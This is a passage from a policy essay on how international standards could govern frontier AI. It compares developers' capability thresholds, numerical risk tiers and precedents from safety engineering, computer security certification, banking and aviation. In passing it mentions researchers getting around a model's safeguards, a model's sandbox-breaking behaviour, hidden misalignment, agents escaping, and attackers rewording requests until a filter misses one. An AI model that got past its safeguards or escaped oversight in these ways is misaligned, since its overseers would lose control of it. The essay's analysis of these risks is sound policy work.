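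The American government restricted the earlier versions together but released them on different terms. The export-control order that froze Anthropic's models in June covered both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Anthropic said the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). When the controls ended, Fable became available worldwide again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), but Mythos was cleared only for American organisations.

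Both decisions make some sense. If an attacker can easily remove Fable's safeguards, the difference between Fable and Mythos hardly matters, and a regulator should judge the model. If the safeguards hold, the two products carry different risks. A regulator therefore has to test the safeguards before deciding how much to rely on them.

Anthropic already divides its tests this way. It tests Mythos to learn what the model can do and Fable to learn what the public will experience, and it states which one it used. It found that Mythos could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and it added biological safeguards to Fable in response. However, the system card describes Mythos in one place as having "more permissive safeguards" and in another as having none. A common standard would need to define each version more carefully, or two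 companies could report results for "the model without safeguards" and mean different things.

Users can't always tell from a product's name which model is answering. When Fable 5.2, released in November, blocks a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, responds instead. When it blocks a biology request, Opus 5 responds, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A customer of one product may therefore get answers from three models, and an assessor would have to test all three.

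Safeguards can also change faster than models. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's protection is just as robust, which would mean it now blocks fewer harmless requests. An outsider would have to repeat the safeguard tests to confirm this. An ordinary benchmark would be little help, because models with different safeguards can score about the same. On Anthropic's test of scientific work by agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 75.3%, although only one is supposed to help with advanced hacking.

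A sensible standard would set different requirements for the model, the product and the deployment. It would require developers to test the model for dangerous abilities and protect it against theft. Requirements for refusals, monitoring and customer vetting would apply to the product. Accuracy in triage would be assessed for each deployment, because it depends on the hospital's patients and on how nurses use the tool. Users might remove the developer's safeguards once they download an open-weight model, so the decision to publish it has to rest mostly on tests of the model without them.

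### A common core and its profiles

One compromise is to write a common core and add profiles, which adapt the general standard to particular classes of product or use. The core could require every developer of a highly capable model to test it for dangerous abilities, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. An open-weight profile could replace monitoring with stricter tests before the weights are published. A biological profile could limit access to vetted users and cover small specialised models that the core would miss. A medical profile could set the tests for triage, and the vendor could rely on the developer's results for the core requirements.

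The main drawback is complexity, and the EU has already had to deal with some of it. The AI Act and the EU's machinery law both applied to AI in machines, which risked duplication. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the 2026 amendments therefore moved machinery out of the Act's full high-risk rules, and the European Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the machinery law. Officials will then have to keep the protections in the two laws consistent. For other products, the Commission can limit duties under the Act where existing law protects people at least as well, so someone has to compare the two sets of requirements in detail.

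The work grows quickly with the number of profiles. With 20 core requirements and 10 profiles, drafters would have to check up to 200 combinations for conflicts. They would also have to compare 45 pairs of profiles, because one product can need two of them, such as a hospital triage tool that runs on an open-weight model. Companies would have reason to argue for the lightest profile, and regulators would need staff who could tell when the argument was wrong.

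Updates make this even harder. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 after about ten weeks. If a triage vendor built its tool on such a model and the medical profile required a six-month trial, the model could be two versions out of date before the trial ended. The vendor could keep using the old version only while the developer supported it. Otherwise, the standard would need a rule for which model changes are small enough to leave the earlier results valid.

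## How much risk should each level allow?

Even if every government accepted the same hacking test and every tester agreed that a model had scored 70, governments would still have to decide whether 70 was too high. More testing can't settle that, because the limit depends on how much risk people will accept, and countries don't all face the same risk. A country whose hospitals run on old software is in more danger from a model that scores 70 than one that has just replaced its systems.

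### Capability, risk and outcome thresholds

A capability threshold, such as 60 networks out of 100, is based only on what a model can do. A risk threshold combines the probability of harm with its severity, and might allow at most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that a model contributes to an attack costing over $10 billion. An outcome threshold is defined by a harm, such as a week-long power cut in a large city, and assessors work out which abilities could cause it.

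*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety frameworks of five developers with international standards for risk management. Most of the companies set capability thresholds, although the "intolerable" risks in the Seoul commitments of 2024 seem to call for risk thresholds. Meta is the exception, since it defines its thresholds by outcomes.

Developers have a practical reason to prefer capability thresholds. Caputo and colleagues explain that tests of ability are fairly simple to run and don't require the developer to estimate how likely and how severe a harm would be. Such estimates can be very uncertain. Suppose 200 criminal groups a year try to use a model for a major attack, 1 in 20 gets past its safeguards, and 1 in 100 of those succeeds. That makes one successful attack every ten years. If each of the three figures could be three times too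 high or too low, the true rate could be anywhere from one successful attack every 270 years to 2.7 a year.

A capability threshold hides this uncertainty but doesn't remove it, because anyone who sets the threshold at 60 networks is guessing about the attackers and the safeguards, even if they never write the guess down.

Legislators seem more comfortable with limits based on outcomes. In 2026 Anthropic showed American lawmakers a draft bill under which the government could block a frontier model only if grave harm was both foreseeable and imminent. Grave harm meant more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or badly hurt. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* points out that a foreseeable risk of $900 million would not qualify. According to a Bulgarian account of Politico's reporting, *Риск за $1 млрд. и животът на 50 души*, the wording resembles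 California's law, and none of the AI incidents reported so far has caused that much harm.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a far higher threshold than Anthropic's bill. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A foreseeable $5 billion cyberattack would therefore be well above the bill's threshold and far below OpenAI's. Neither document gives a probability, so two officials could apply the same threshold and disagree about whether a 1% chance of such harm meets it.

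### What three developers promise

The table compares the biological levels of three developers. OpenAI's come from its April 2025 framework, and Anthropic's come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. Anthropic describes its two levels in words there and calls them CB-1 and CB-2 elsewhere. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", and it sharpened their definitions in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). It added another kind, "tracked capability levels", in April 2026.

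| Level | What triggers it in biology | What must follow | Who decides | If a rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Meaningful help for a novice to create a known threat | Safeguards against misuse before release, and security controls during development | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | OpenAI may adjust its requirements |
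| OpenAI, Critical | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model can make a regulated or new one without human help | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | As above | As above |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it | Filters on requests, vetting of trusted users, regular attempts to break the safeguards, and protection against theft | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic keeps to its own plan but does not promise to meet its stricter advice for the industry |
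| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-funded team can use the model in place of a world-leading specialist to develop and use a new weapon | The same protections for a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers | As above | As above |
| Google DeepMind, critical capability level | Help for actors with low to medium resources | The strictest governance and safeguards, some of which begin before a model reaches the level | Its AGI Safety Council has responsibility for the risk | The Seoul pledge it signed makes no exception |

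All three companies signed the Seoul pledge to hold back models that are too risky. The terms quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) make no exception for what rivals do, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since allowed for one. According to the headline of an April press report, *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), the company may do so if another laboratory releases a high-risk system.

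Anthropic made its change in February 2026, with version 3.0 of its policy. Earlier versions committed the company to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For CB-2, it recommends that the industry adopt safeguards that would defeat even well-funded attackers, but Anthropic itself plans only to extend its existing protections.

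For models that could automate AI research, the policy also includes promises that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If every competitor has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match them. Its commitment is weakest in a close race against a careless rival, which is probably when the danger is greatest, though Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

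OpenAI's Critical level shows how much depends on the company's own judgement. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for its coming model, Astra. By 18 August, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company was rewriting the framework and had introduced monitoring that added about 20% to its computing costs. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was at the Critical level and described stronger safeguards for its release.

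A second Critical model followed in October. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI sells it to ordinary subscribers and suggests using it to enter invoices into accounting software. So OpenAI can release a Critical model to the public once it is satisfied with the model's safeguards. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk but doesn't say how much may remain. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complained that the 2025 version was not much of a commitment because it left this open.

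### Why the levels do not match

OpenAI's High and Critical levels resemble Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2, but High probably covers some models that CB-1 does not. For example, a model that teaches a biology graduate to produce a known pathogen, but gives no help with spreading it, would reach High, which concerns creating the threat. It probably wouldn't reach CB-1, because Anthropic's definition also includes using the weapon.

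Suppose a model can run an automated laboratory and make a known, regulated pathogen without human help. OpenAI would class it as Critical and would have to stop development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic would class it as CB-1 at most, because the weapon isn't new, and could continue with the protections it already has.

The companies also measure help against different baselines. The baseline for OpenAI's High level is the tools available in 2021, while the baseline for CB-2 is a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. Help that a 2023 chatbot could already give would count under OpenAI's definition but not under CB-2.

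Anthropic's policy has no cybersecurity level comparable to OpenAI's. Both companies set a level for AI that speeds up AI research, but OpenAI's Critical level requires about five times the pace of 2024, while Anthropic's threshold requires a doubling of the rate of progress that is likely to lead to further acceleration. A model that tripled the pace could meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's, unless it also met OpenAI's alternative test by being a superhuman research scientist.

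A label's meaning can change even within one company. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model was Critical if it enabled anyone to create a known biological threat. Under the 2025 version, a model with that ability alone is High. The Critical threshold for cybersecurity, by contrast, became easier to reach. It once required working attacks "across all software projects" and now requires them in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, and revised its definition of CB-2 in May 2026.

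An international standard therefore couldn't adopt "High or its equivalent" as a level. It would have to specify who receives the help, what those people could have done without it, which stages of an attack count, and how bad the result must be.

### Putting numbers on the tiers

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's experts preferred numerical tiers. In one example from Caputo and colleagues, an 85% chance of a minor harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, but a 95% chance of the minor harm or a 5% chance of the serious one would not be. Someone still has to choose the figures, but others can see and dispute them.

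Numerical limits would also allow a risk budget, in which the developer chooses its own safeguards as long as the remaining risk stays within a limit. Suppose a model without safeguards has a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of causing a disaster, and the limit is 1 in 10,000. A filter that stops 80% of dangerous requests brings the risk down to 1 in 5,000. Monitoring that catches half of the rest brings it to 1 in 10,000. But if the tricks that defeat the filter also defeat the monitoring, the risk stays at 1 in 5,000, twice the limit. Caputo and colleagues recommend a margin for error that is larger in the higher tiers. They think it may be better for a regulator to prescribe the safeguards instead while nobody can reliably measure how well safeguards work.

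The participants doubted that numbers would work for every risk. They thought cybersecurity was the most promising field, because organisations already report attacks and small harms will probably appear before large ones. Loss of control over an AI system is much harder to quantify because the possible results vary so widely, and damage to fundamental rights may not be quantifiable at all. For such risks, they suggested describing a set of harmful scenarios and basing the tiers on how much of a scenario has come true. But a model would then reach the top tier only after the whole scenario had happened, which is too late to prevent an irreversible disaster.

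Ziosi and colleagues found a similar gap in the companies' frameworks. Under risk management standards, an organisation defines its criteria by consequences and likelihood, and several high-risk industries use numerical limits. The AI companies rarely explain how a test result translates into consequences or likelihood. Even within one company, it isn't clear that levels with similar names represent similar risks. The researchers recommend that developers justify each threshold, tie it to severity and likelihood, and make the levels comparable. They don't suggest applying the existing standards unchanged, since these are abstract, predate general-purpose AI, and are reviewed only every few years.

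Anthropic has moved some way in this direction. Anthropic (2026) says its new risk reports "quantify risk" across its deployed models. But the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) are still made in words rather than numbers. For example, expected harm from known misalignment is "low", and severe hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". One reader may take "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 20 and another 1 in 10,000, and only the second would be acceptable for a catastrophe.

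### Adding up the risk from many models

A risk limit that looks strict for one model can allow a much higher total risk across many models. Suppose the standard allows each model a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and there are 20 models whose risks are independent. The chance that all 20 get through a year safely is 0.9999²⁰, or about 99.8%. That leaves about a 0.2% chance of at least one catastrophe each year, or about 2% over ten years. With the 357 models that may exceed the European computation threshold by 2030, the chance would be about 3.5% a year.

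To keep the total risk at 1 in 10,000, the standard would have to limit each of the 20 models to about 1 in 200,000. Regulators would also need to decide what counts as a model. If the limit applies to each new version separately, a company that releases five versions a year and keeps them all on sale is allowed five times as much risk as a company that releases one. A limit for each developer would avoid this, but a new developer would then need a share of the total when existing companies had already used it up.

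The risks from different models aren't really independent, and how much this matters depends on the danger. If a few terrorist groups would misuse whichever model was easiest to misuse, a twentieth model with similar safeguards adds little risk, because the groups already have nineteen. Accidents are closer to independent, since one laboratory's agent can escape whether or not another's does. Systems may also interact and cause harm that no test of a single model would reveal. Caputo and colleagues point out that society accepts the risk from all companies together, while most discussion concerns one company at a time.

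### The argument over marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to the risk that already exists. A developer might argue that if a rival's model already helps people make a weapon, keeping its own off the market protects nobody. Anthropic goes further, arguing that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models.

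The baseline can rise with each release. If ten developers in turn each add 10% to the existing risk, the total grows to 2.6 times its starting level, even though each increase looks small. A fixed baseline prevents this, such as OpenAI's, which is the set of tools available in 2021, but an exception for what rivals have released can bring the problem back.

Anthropic has some safeguards against its own abuse of the argument. When it relies heavily on marginal risk, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision, and the company says it will disclose when the absolute risk is significant. Some critics still see the policy as a retreat. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees describing the earlier policy as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi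 reports that Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, included the change in a list of complaints about the company. Dario Amodei replied with a list of costly precautions, including strict biological filters and the delayed release of Mythos. These precautions show that the company will sometimes give up money for safety, but outsiders can't use them to predict when it will do so next, as they could with a firm threshold.

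The marginal argument is strongest as a case for a common standard, because a rule that applies to every developer keeps rivals from being careless. Anthropic itself says its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties enforced them on all relevant developers.

### Benefits, and who receives them

A risk tolerance that ignores benefits allows the same risk from a model that finds new antibiotics as from one that writes advertisements. Caputo and colleagues accept that withholding a useful system means losing its benefits, but they see no good way yet to weigh benefits against risks. Nobody can say in advance how much one model will contribute to a cure for cancer, or how much economic growth would justify a given risk of a terrorist attack. Caputo and colleagues suggest that a standard should concentrate on harm until the measurements improve. Microsoft already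 considers whether a model's benefits outweigh its remaining risk before deploying it.

Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build and test their systems, so he rejects the usual view that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. That is a good argument for requiring safeguards before anyone weighs benefits. But some risk will remain even with the best safeguards, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it.

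Countries may disagree about how much risk to allow because they receive different shares of the benefits. In a hypothetical example, a model produces $100 billion a year in benefits worldwide and $40 billion in expected harm, mostly from a possible pandemic. The developer's home country gets about $80 billion of the benefits, and the other 199 countries get $100 million each. The expected harm falls equally on all 200 countries, at $200 million each. The world gains $60 billion overall, but every country except the developer's loses $100 million.

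The home country could cover the others' losses with about $20 billion, a quarter of its gain, but nobody has agreed to this. Benefits also spread over time, as medicines lose their patents and software becomes cheaper, but these later benefits don't help people who die in the pandemic. A country can't avoid the risk by banning the model at home, because a virus or a cyberattack can still arrive from abroad.

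Caputo and colleagues argue that governments and public deliberation should determine how much risk a society accepts, and they mention surveys of the affected population as one starting point. But a national survey would leave out most of the people a pandemic could affect.

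## Have international standards in other fields covered such different things?

Regulators in other fields also have to decide how much risk to accept, and several apply one international standard to very different things. On 1 July 2026, Sam Altman named global aviation rules, international financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency as models for AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Aviation and banking are useful precedents, as are IEC 61508, for safety equipment, and the Common Criteria, for computer security. Both of these technical standards have numbered levels much like the proposed risk tiers.

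### IEC 61508 and the failure rate

IEC 61508, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electronic systems that keep machinery safe, such as a sensor and valve that cut off the fuel to an overheating boiler. Its common scale is the safety integrity level (SIL), which runs from 1 to 4, with fewer failures allowed at each higher level. The software company itemis lists the bands of allowed failures for each level in its glossary.

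| Level | Equipment that seldom has to act: chance of failure each time | Equipment in frequent or constant use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Engineers choose the level based on the danger. Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank becomes dangerous once every ten years, and the owner will accept at most one burst in 50,000 years. The automatic shutoff may fail at most once in 5,000 emergencies, which requires SIL 3. If a separate relief valve handles nine out of ten emergencies, the shutoff may fail up to once in 500, and SIL 2 is enough. The ILO Encyclopaedia describes the same reasoning, in which a hazard analysis sets the target for each protection system as one of several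 layers.

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to each safety function, so one factory can have a SIL 3 shutoff and a SIL 1 alarm. The equivalent for AI would be to rate each safeguard, such as a filter on requests about weapons, rather than the whole model. That would avoid part of the problem with a single capability scale, because a regulator could require the access controls on both a chatbot and a protein-design program to fail less than once in 1,000 attempts.

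Many industries have their own standards in the same family. Prelectronics, a maker of industrial electronics, lists versions for process plants, machinery, cars, railways and medical devices. This arrangement is similar to a common core with profiles. Despite the common scale, industries don't always set levels in the same way. According to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the method for choosing a level depends on the sector and the circumstances, and the car industry replaced the four levels with its own scale, from A to D.

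The failure rates in the table are also hard to establish by testing. To show with 95% confidence that a device fails less than once in 100 emergencies, a tester needs about 300 trials without a failure. For SIL 4, the tester needs about 30,000 such trials or, if the equipment is in constant use, about 34,000 years of operation without a failure. Engineers therefore calculate the rate from the known failure rates of components and the number of backups.

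Software doesn't wear out as a valve does, and a program with a bug fails every time the same conditions arise, so there is no component failure rate to look up. The standard relies instead on evidence of careful development, such as quality control and systematic checking, from which an assessor can reasonably conclude that the system qualifies for its level. Neural networks would be even harder to assess this way, because their developers never wrote out the rules that an assessor would want to check.

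### The Common Criteria and the level of evidence

Governments use the Common Criteria to evaluate the security of products as different as databases, fingerprint readers and disk encryption. All the evaluations draw on the same catalogue of requirements and the same seven evaluation assurance levels. The security functions vary, and a protection profile lists those that a class of product needs. The levels, as Common Criteria (2022) defines them, are listed below with the strength of attacker that the product has to resist.

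| Level | What the evaluators examine | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the product does what its documentation describes; the developer need not help | Not stated |
| 2 | Also a basic design and the developer's own tests | Basic |
| 3 | Also controls on the development environment, and wider test coverage | Basic |
| 4 | Also a fuller design and the implementation, such as source code | Enhanced basic |
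| 5 | Also partly formal descriptions of the design | Moderate |
| 6 | Also a formal model of selected security policies | High |
| 7 | Also a formal high-level design; evaluators confirm all of the developer's tests, not a sample | High |

A higher level means that evaluators examined the product more thoroughly, not that the product is more secure. A firewall that claims to block only one kind of attack could reach Level 4, while one that blocks ten kinds reaches only Level 2. In the terms used earlier for AI approval, higher levels require more evidence, but the profile sets the claims.

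The highest levels are practical for few products. Common Criteria describes Level 4 as the highest that developers can probably afford to apply to an existing product line, and limits the practical use of Level 7 to products with a narrow security function that suits formal analysis. The Future of Life Institute's Tier 3 would require a formal proof for the most general and autonomous AI systems. That requirement is likely to be hard to meet, because formal proofs are practical only for narrow functions even in computer security, where engineers write the code themselves.

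### Where trust between states ran out

Mutual recognition saves a company from having the same product evaluated in every country. Under an arrangement from May 2000, members accepted each other's certificates up to Level 4. Gerald Krummeck, the head of a German testing laboratory, wrote in atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012) that some members had apparently stopped trusting foreign certificates at levels they used to accept.

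In September that year the member governments proposed to remedy this by writing shared profiles detailed enough for laboratories in different countries to get comparable results. Common Criteria's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012) records that all of them supported the profiles, but two objected to limiting recognition to Level 2 for products without one. The members ratified the change in September 2014. Other member countries still recognize certificates issued strictly under a shared profile, but they recognize other certificates only up to Level 2, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, Germany's information security office.

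The reason is that evaluations become harder to check at higher levels. At Level 1, an evaluator compares a product with its manual, and a colleague abroad can repeat the comparison. At Level 5, the evaluator studies the design and tries to think of a new attack. Success depends on skill, and a foreign government can't easily tell a thorough search that found nothing from a careless search. To repeat the work, it would need the design documents and months of an expert's time.

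Mistakes also do more harm at higher levels, because buyers ask for high assurance when they have the most to protect. The government that relies on a bad certificate suffers the damage, while the one that issued it may lose only some reputation. The issuing government's intelligence service might even prefer a flaw that nobody else knew about. A state therefore has the most reason to distrust another government's certificates at the high levels, where it is also least able to check them.

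Krummeck thought that shared profiles would not solve this. He compared evaluators to doctors and judges, who use checklists but also need experience and common sense, and he predicted that evaluations reduced to a checklist would be worthless. He preferred qualified laboratories that explained their reasoning, so that others could challenge it. A commenter on his post pointed out that he had not addressed time, since evaluations took so long that laboratories were certifying products no longer on sale.

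Even the strictest evaluations can miss flaws. In 2024 a researcher disclosed a flaw in security chips from Infineon, one of the largest makers, that had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels. An attacker needed physical access to the device to copy its secret key. Some products certified by BSI apparently had the flaw and needed new certificates after a software update, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*.

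Common Criteria membership still grew, reaching 36 countries by August 2025 according to its *News and Events* (2025), but the five newest joined only to accept certificates, not to issue them. Britain stopped issuing them in 2019, citing limited demand from buyers and developers, but the European Union set up its own scheme under the same criteria. Only national authorities may certify products at "high" assurance under that scheme, according to BSI's *Certification Report EUCC-3087-2025-12-0001* (2025). States may trust one another more within a small group that shares laws and courts than across all 36 countries.

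### The Basel rules and the capital ratio

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets minimum levels of capital, roughly the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. It measures capital as a share of risk-weighted assets. Under the standard formula, bonds of a very safe government can have a weight of zero and a loan to an unrated company a weight of 100%. A bank with $100 billion of each has $100 billion in risk-weighted assets, so it needs $8 billion of capital at the minimum ratio of 8%. Supervisors can therefore apply the same minimum ratio to a mortgage lender and a trading bank.

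Banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide face higher capital requirements. The Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) names 29 of them in five groups. According to S&P Global (2025), banks in the first three groups have to hold extra capital equal to 1%, 1.5% and 2% of their risk-weighted assets. It reports that Bank of America and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China moved from the second group to the third in November 2025. For a bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, that move raises the capital requirement by $5 billion.

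The grading of banks works much as AI tiers would. Basel Committee (2025) describes how supervisors combine indicators for each bank into a score and compare it with published thresholds, including a cut-off for joining the list. The indicators measure a bank's share of a worldwide total, so if every large bank doubled in size and complexity, no bank's score would change. Hassabis's moving threshold for frontier AI has a similar weakness.

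Basel also shows the danger of letting companies measure their own risk. Supervisors have let large banks estimate risk weights with internal models, which can be more accurate than a formula because the bank knows its borrowers. But a bank that estimates lower risk needs less capital and can earn more from the same money. The latest rules therefore require a bank's risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of what the standard formula gives. If the formula gives $400 billion and the bank's model gives $200 billion, the bank has to use $290 billion.

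The United States may go further. Its largest banks now calculate their capital ratio both ways and follow the stricter result, and proposals from March 2026 would abolish the version based on internal models, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* (2026). An AI developer that writes its own risk assessment has the same conflict of interest as a bank, and far less data. A floor might work well for AI too, by letting developers use their own estimates to argue for lighter safeguards but never go below a fixed minimum for the tier.

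The Committee cannot force a country to adopt its rules, and adoption has been uneven. It published the last parts of the current version, Basel III, between 2017 and 2019, and they were due from January 2023. Basel Committee (2026) reports that three quarters of the member jurisdictions had published final rules for all of these parts by 30 September 2026. Adoption also varies by subject. The revised credit-risk rules were in force in about 80% of jurisdictions at the end of September 2025, according to Basel Committee (2025), while the market-risk rules were in force in nearly 40%, according to a breakdown by the Basel Committee.

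The United States is the most awkward case because so many of the largest banks are American. In 2023 its regulators proposed rules that departed from the agreed text and would have raised capital requirements considerably. The proposal failed after opposition from Congress, the industry and some of the Federal Reserve's own governors (Mondaq, *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms To Capital Requirements*, 2026). A second proposal, in March 2026, would instead lower requirements for the largest banks by up to an estimated 4.8% in aggregate. On 1 December the Federal Reserve was still preparing to finalise it (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026).

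The Basel Committee's main tool is peer review. In late 2025 it graded Britain "largely compliant", the second-highest grade, on two standards, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025). A published grade may embarrass a finance ministry, but it doesn't oblige the ministry to change anything.

### Aviation and the right to differ

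The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets standards under the Chicago Convention of 1944 for aircraft, pilots and air traffic control, among other things. The convention's annex on operating aircraft has separate parts for commercial airlines, private flying and helicopters, and the requirements are strictest for airlines, which carry paying passengers. States must recognise each other's airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences if these meet the minimum standards.

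Article 38 of the convention lets a state depart from a standard if it notifies ICAO of the difference. This keeps states in the system and lets pilots and other governments know where practice differs. An AI standard could include a similar rule. A country that allowed developers to publish the weights of models above a certain capability would have to declare it, and other countries could then plan for the risk.

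Since 1999 the International Civil Aviation Organization has audited states to see whether their regulators have the laws, staff and inspectors to oversee their own aviation industry. It doesn't inspect every airline and can't ground any. The main penalty comes from other countries. When American officials downgraded Mexico's aviation regulator in 2021, Mexican airlines could not add new services to the United States until the rating recovered in 2023.

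Countries still recognize each other's aircraft certificates, even though mutual recognition broke down in computer security at a similar level of danger. This is probably because a bad aircraft certificate eventually leads to an accident that investigators can explain. The system has still failed badly. American regulators had certified Boeing's 737 MAX, and other countries relied heavily on their work, before two crashes killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019. After the second crash, China and several other countries grounded the aircraft before the United States did, and European regulators did their own review before letting it fly again.

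The convention also excludes military, customs and police aircraft. Governments accepted strict common rules for airliners but exempted their air forces, much as the EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for defence. That division is harder to maintain for frontier models, because a defence ministry and a bank might use the same model.

### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

Four conditions helped these standards, though no standard had all four to the same degree. One was a measurable or calculable failure rate. Valves stick, borrowers default and engines stop often enough to produce statistics. The attempts to put numbers on risk tiers showed that AI has no such record for the disasters that most concern regulators.

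Smaller failures are easier to count. A tester can send 30,000 dangerous requests to a filter in an afternoon, and could in principle show that it meets the numerical requirement of SIL 4. But unlike the pressure in a tank, an attacker looks for the safeguard's weak point. If a filter misses one request in 1,000 and an attacker can try 1,000 independent wordings, the attacker has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A failure rate for AI safeguards therefore needs an assumption about how hard the attacker tries, like those already in the Common Criteria.

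Slow technical change also mattered. Common Criteria certificates stay on the official list for five years. The document that defines the assurance levels dates from 2022, and its ISO version was only in its second edition by April 2026 (ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026)). But a frontier model can be out of date within ten weeks, as Claude Fable 5.1 was. Tests become outdated almost as quickly. In the two months between the public releases of GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, OpenAI's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose about eightfold on the same harness, and Astra got close to full marks with a better harness.

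Basel III suggests how far an international standard could lag behind AI. If governments agreed on an AI standard in December 2026 and then moved at the pace of the 2017 banking rules, it would be due in January 2032, and a quarter of them would still lack complete rules in September 2035. But not every part of a standard has to move at the same speed. Supervisors rescore the largest banks every year without renegotiating the capital ratio. An AI standard could likewise fix its levels and duties by treaty and let a technical body change the tests every quarter, if governments were willing to give up control over them.

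SiliconANGLE emphasises the condition of physical inspection. Inspectors can examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant, while developers train frontier models inside data centres with little outside visibility. That contrast is accurate, but physical inspection may matter less than it suggests, because bank capital is a set of entries in a ledger and Common Criteria evaluators work largely from documents and code. Checking any of these requires access, which a law can also require an AI developer to give. A deeper difference is that an accountant can read a ledger, while someone with full access to a model's weights still can't tell from them what the model will do.

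The last condition was a market that shut out those who didn't comply. Mexican airlines needed American routes, so a poor rating harmed them. Britain's withdrawal from the Common Criteria shows that a standard can lose support when buyers don't insist on a certificate. Frontier AI companies want foreign customers, and a large market such as the United States or the EU could make approval a condition of sale. But most frontier developers are American, and a small country that shut out their models might lose more than the developers did. Exclusion also does nothing to control a model that people can download or that its developer uses only internally.

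### How far the comparison goes

The best argument for the analogy is that all four fields brought unlike things under one standard without ranking them on a single scale of power. IEC 61508 grades the reliability of a safety function, and the Common Criteria grade the evidence for a claim. ICAO audits the competence of a state's regulator. Basel comes closest to ranking the regulated companies themselves, but its ranking determines only the surcharge for a few dozen banks. A similar AI standard would focus less on which model is most capable and more on how reliable a model's safeguards are and how much evidence its developer has to show. Such a standard looks achievable, at least for the lower tiers.

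Supporters can also point out that none of the four had ideal conditions at the start, and that waiting for a complete science of measurement would have meant having no standard. Engineers began putting software in safety equipment before anyone had a precise failure rate for it, and the Basel Committee adopted crude risk weights and refined them later.

However, regulators in these fields learned from failures that society could survive. Investigators find out why an aircraft crashed and change the rules, which makes later flights safer. If an AI system could cause a pandemic, there might be no chance to correct the standard afterward, so it would have to be roughly right before there was evidence from failures. Altman and Amodei also draw on different parts of these precedents. Altman wants a forum that sets accepted standards, while Amodei has argued for something closer to the Federal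 Aviation Administration, which can ground aircraft.

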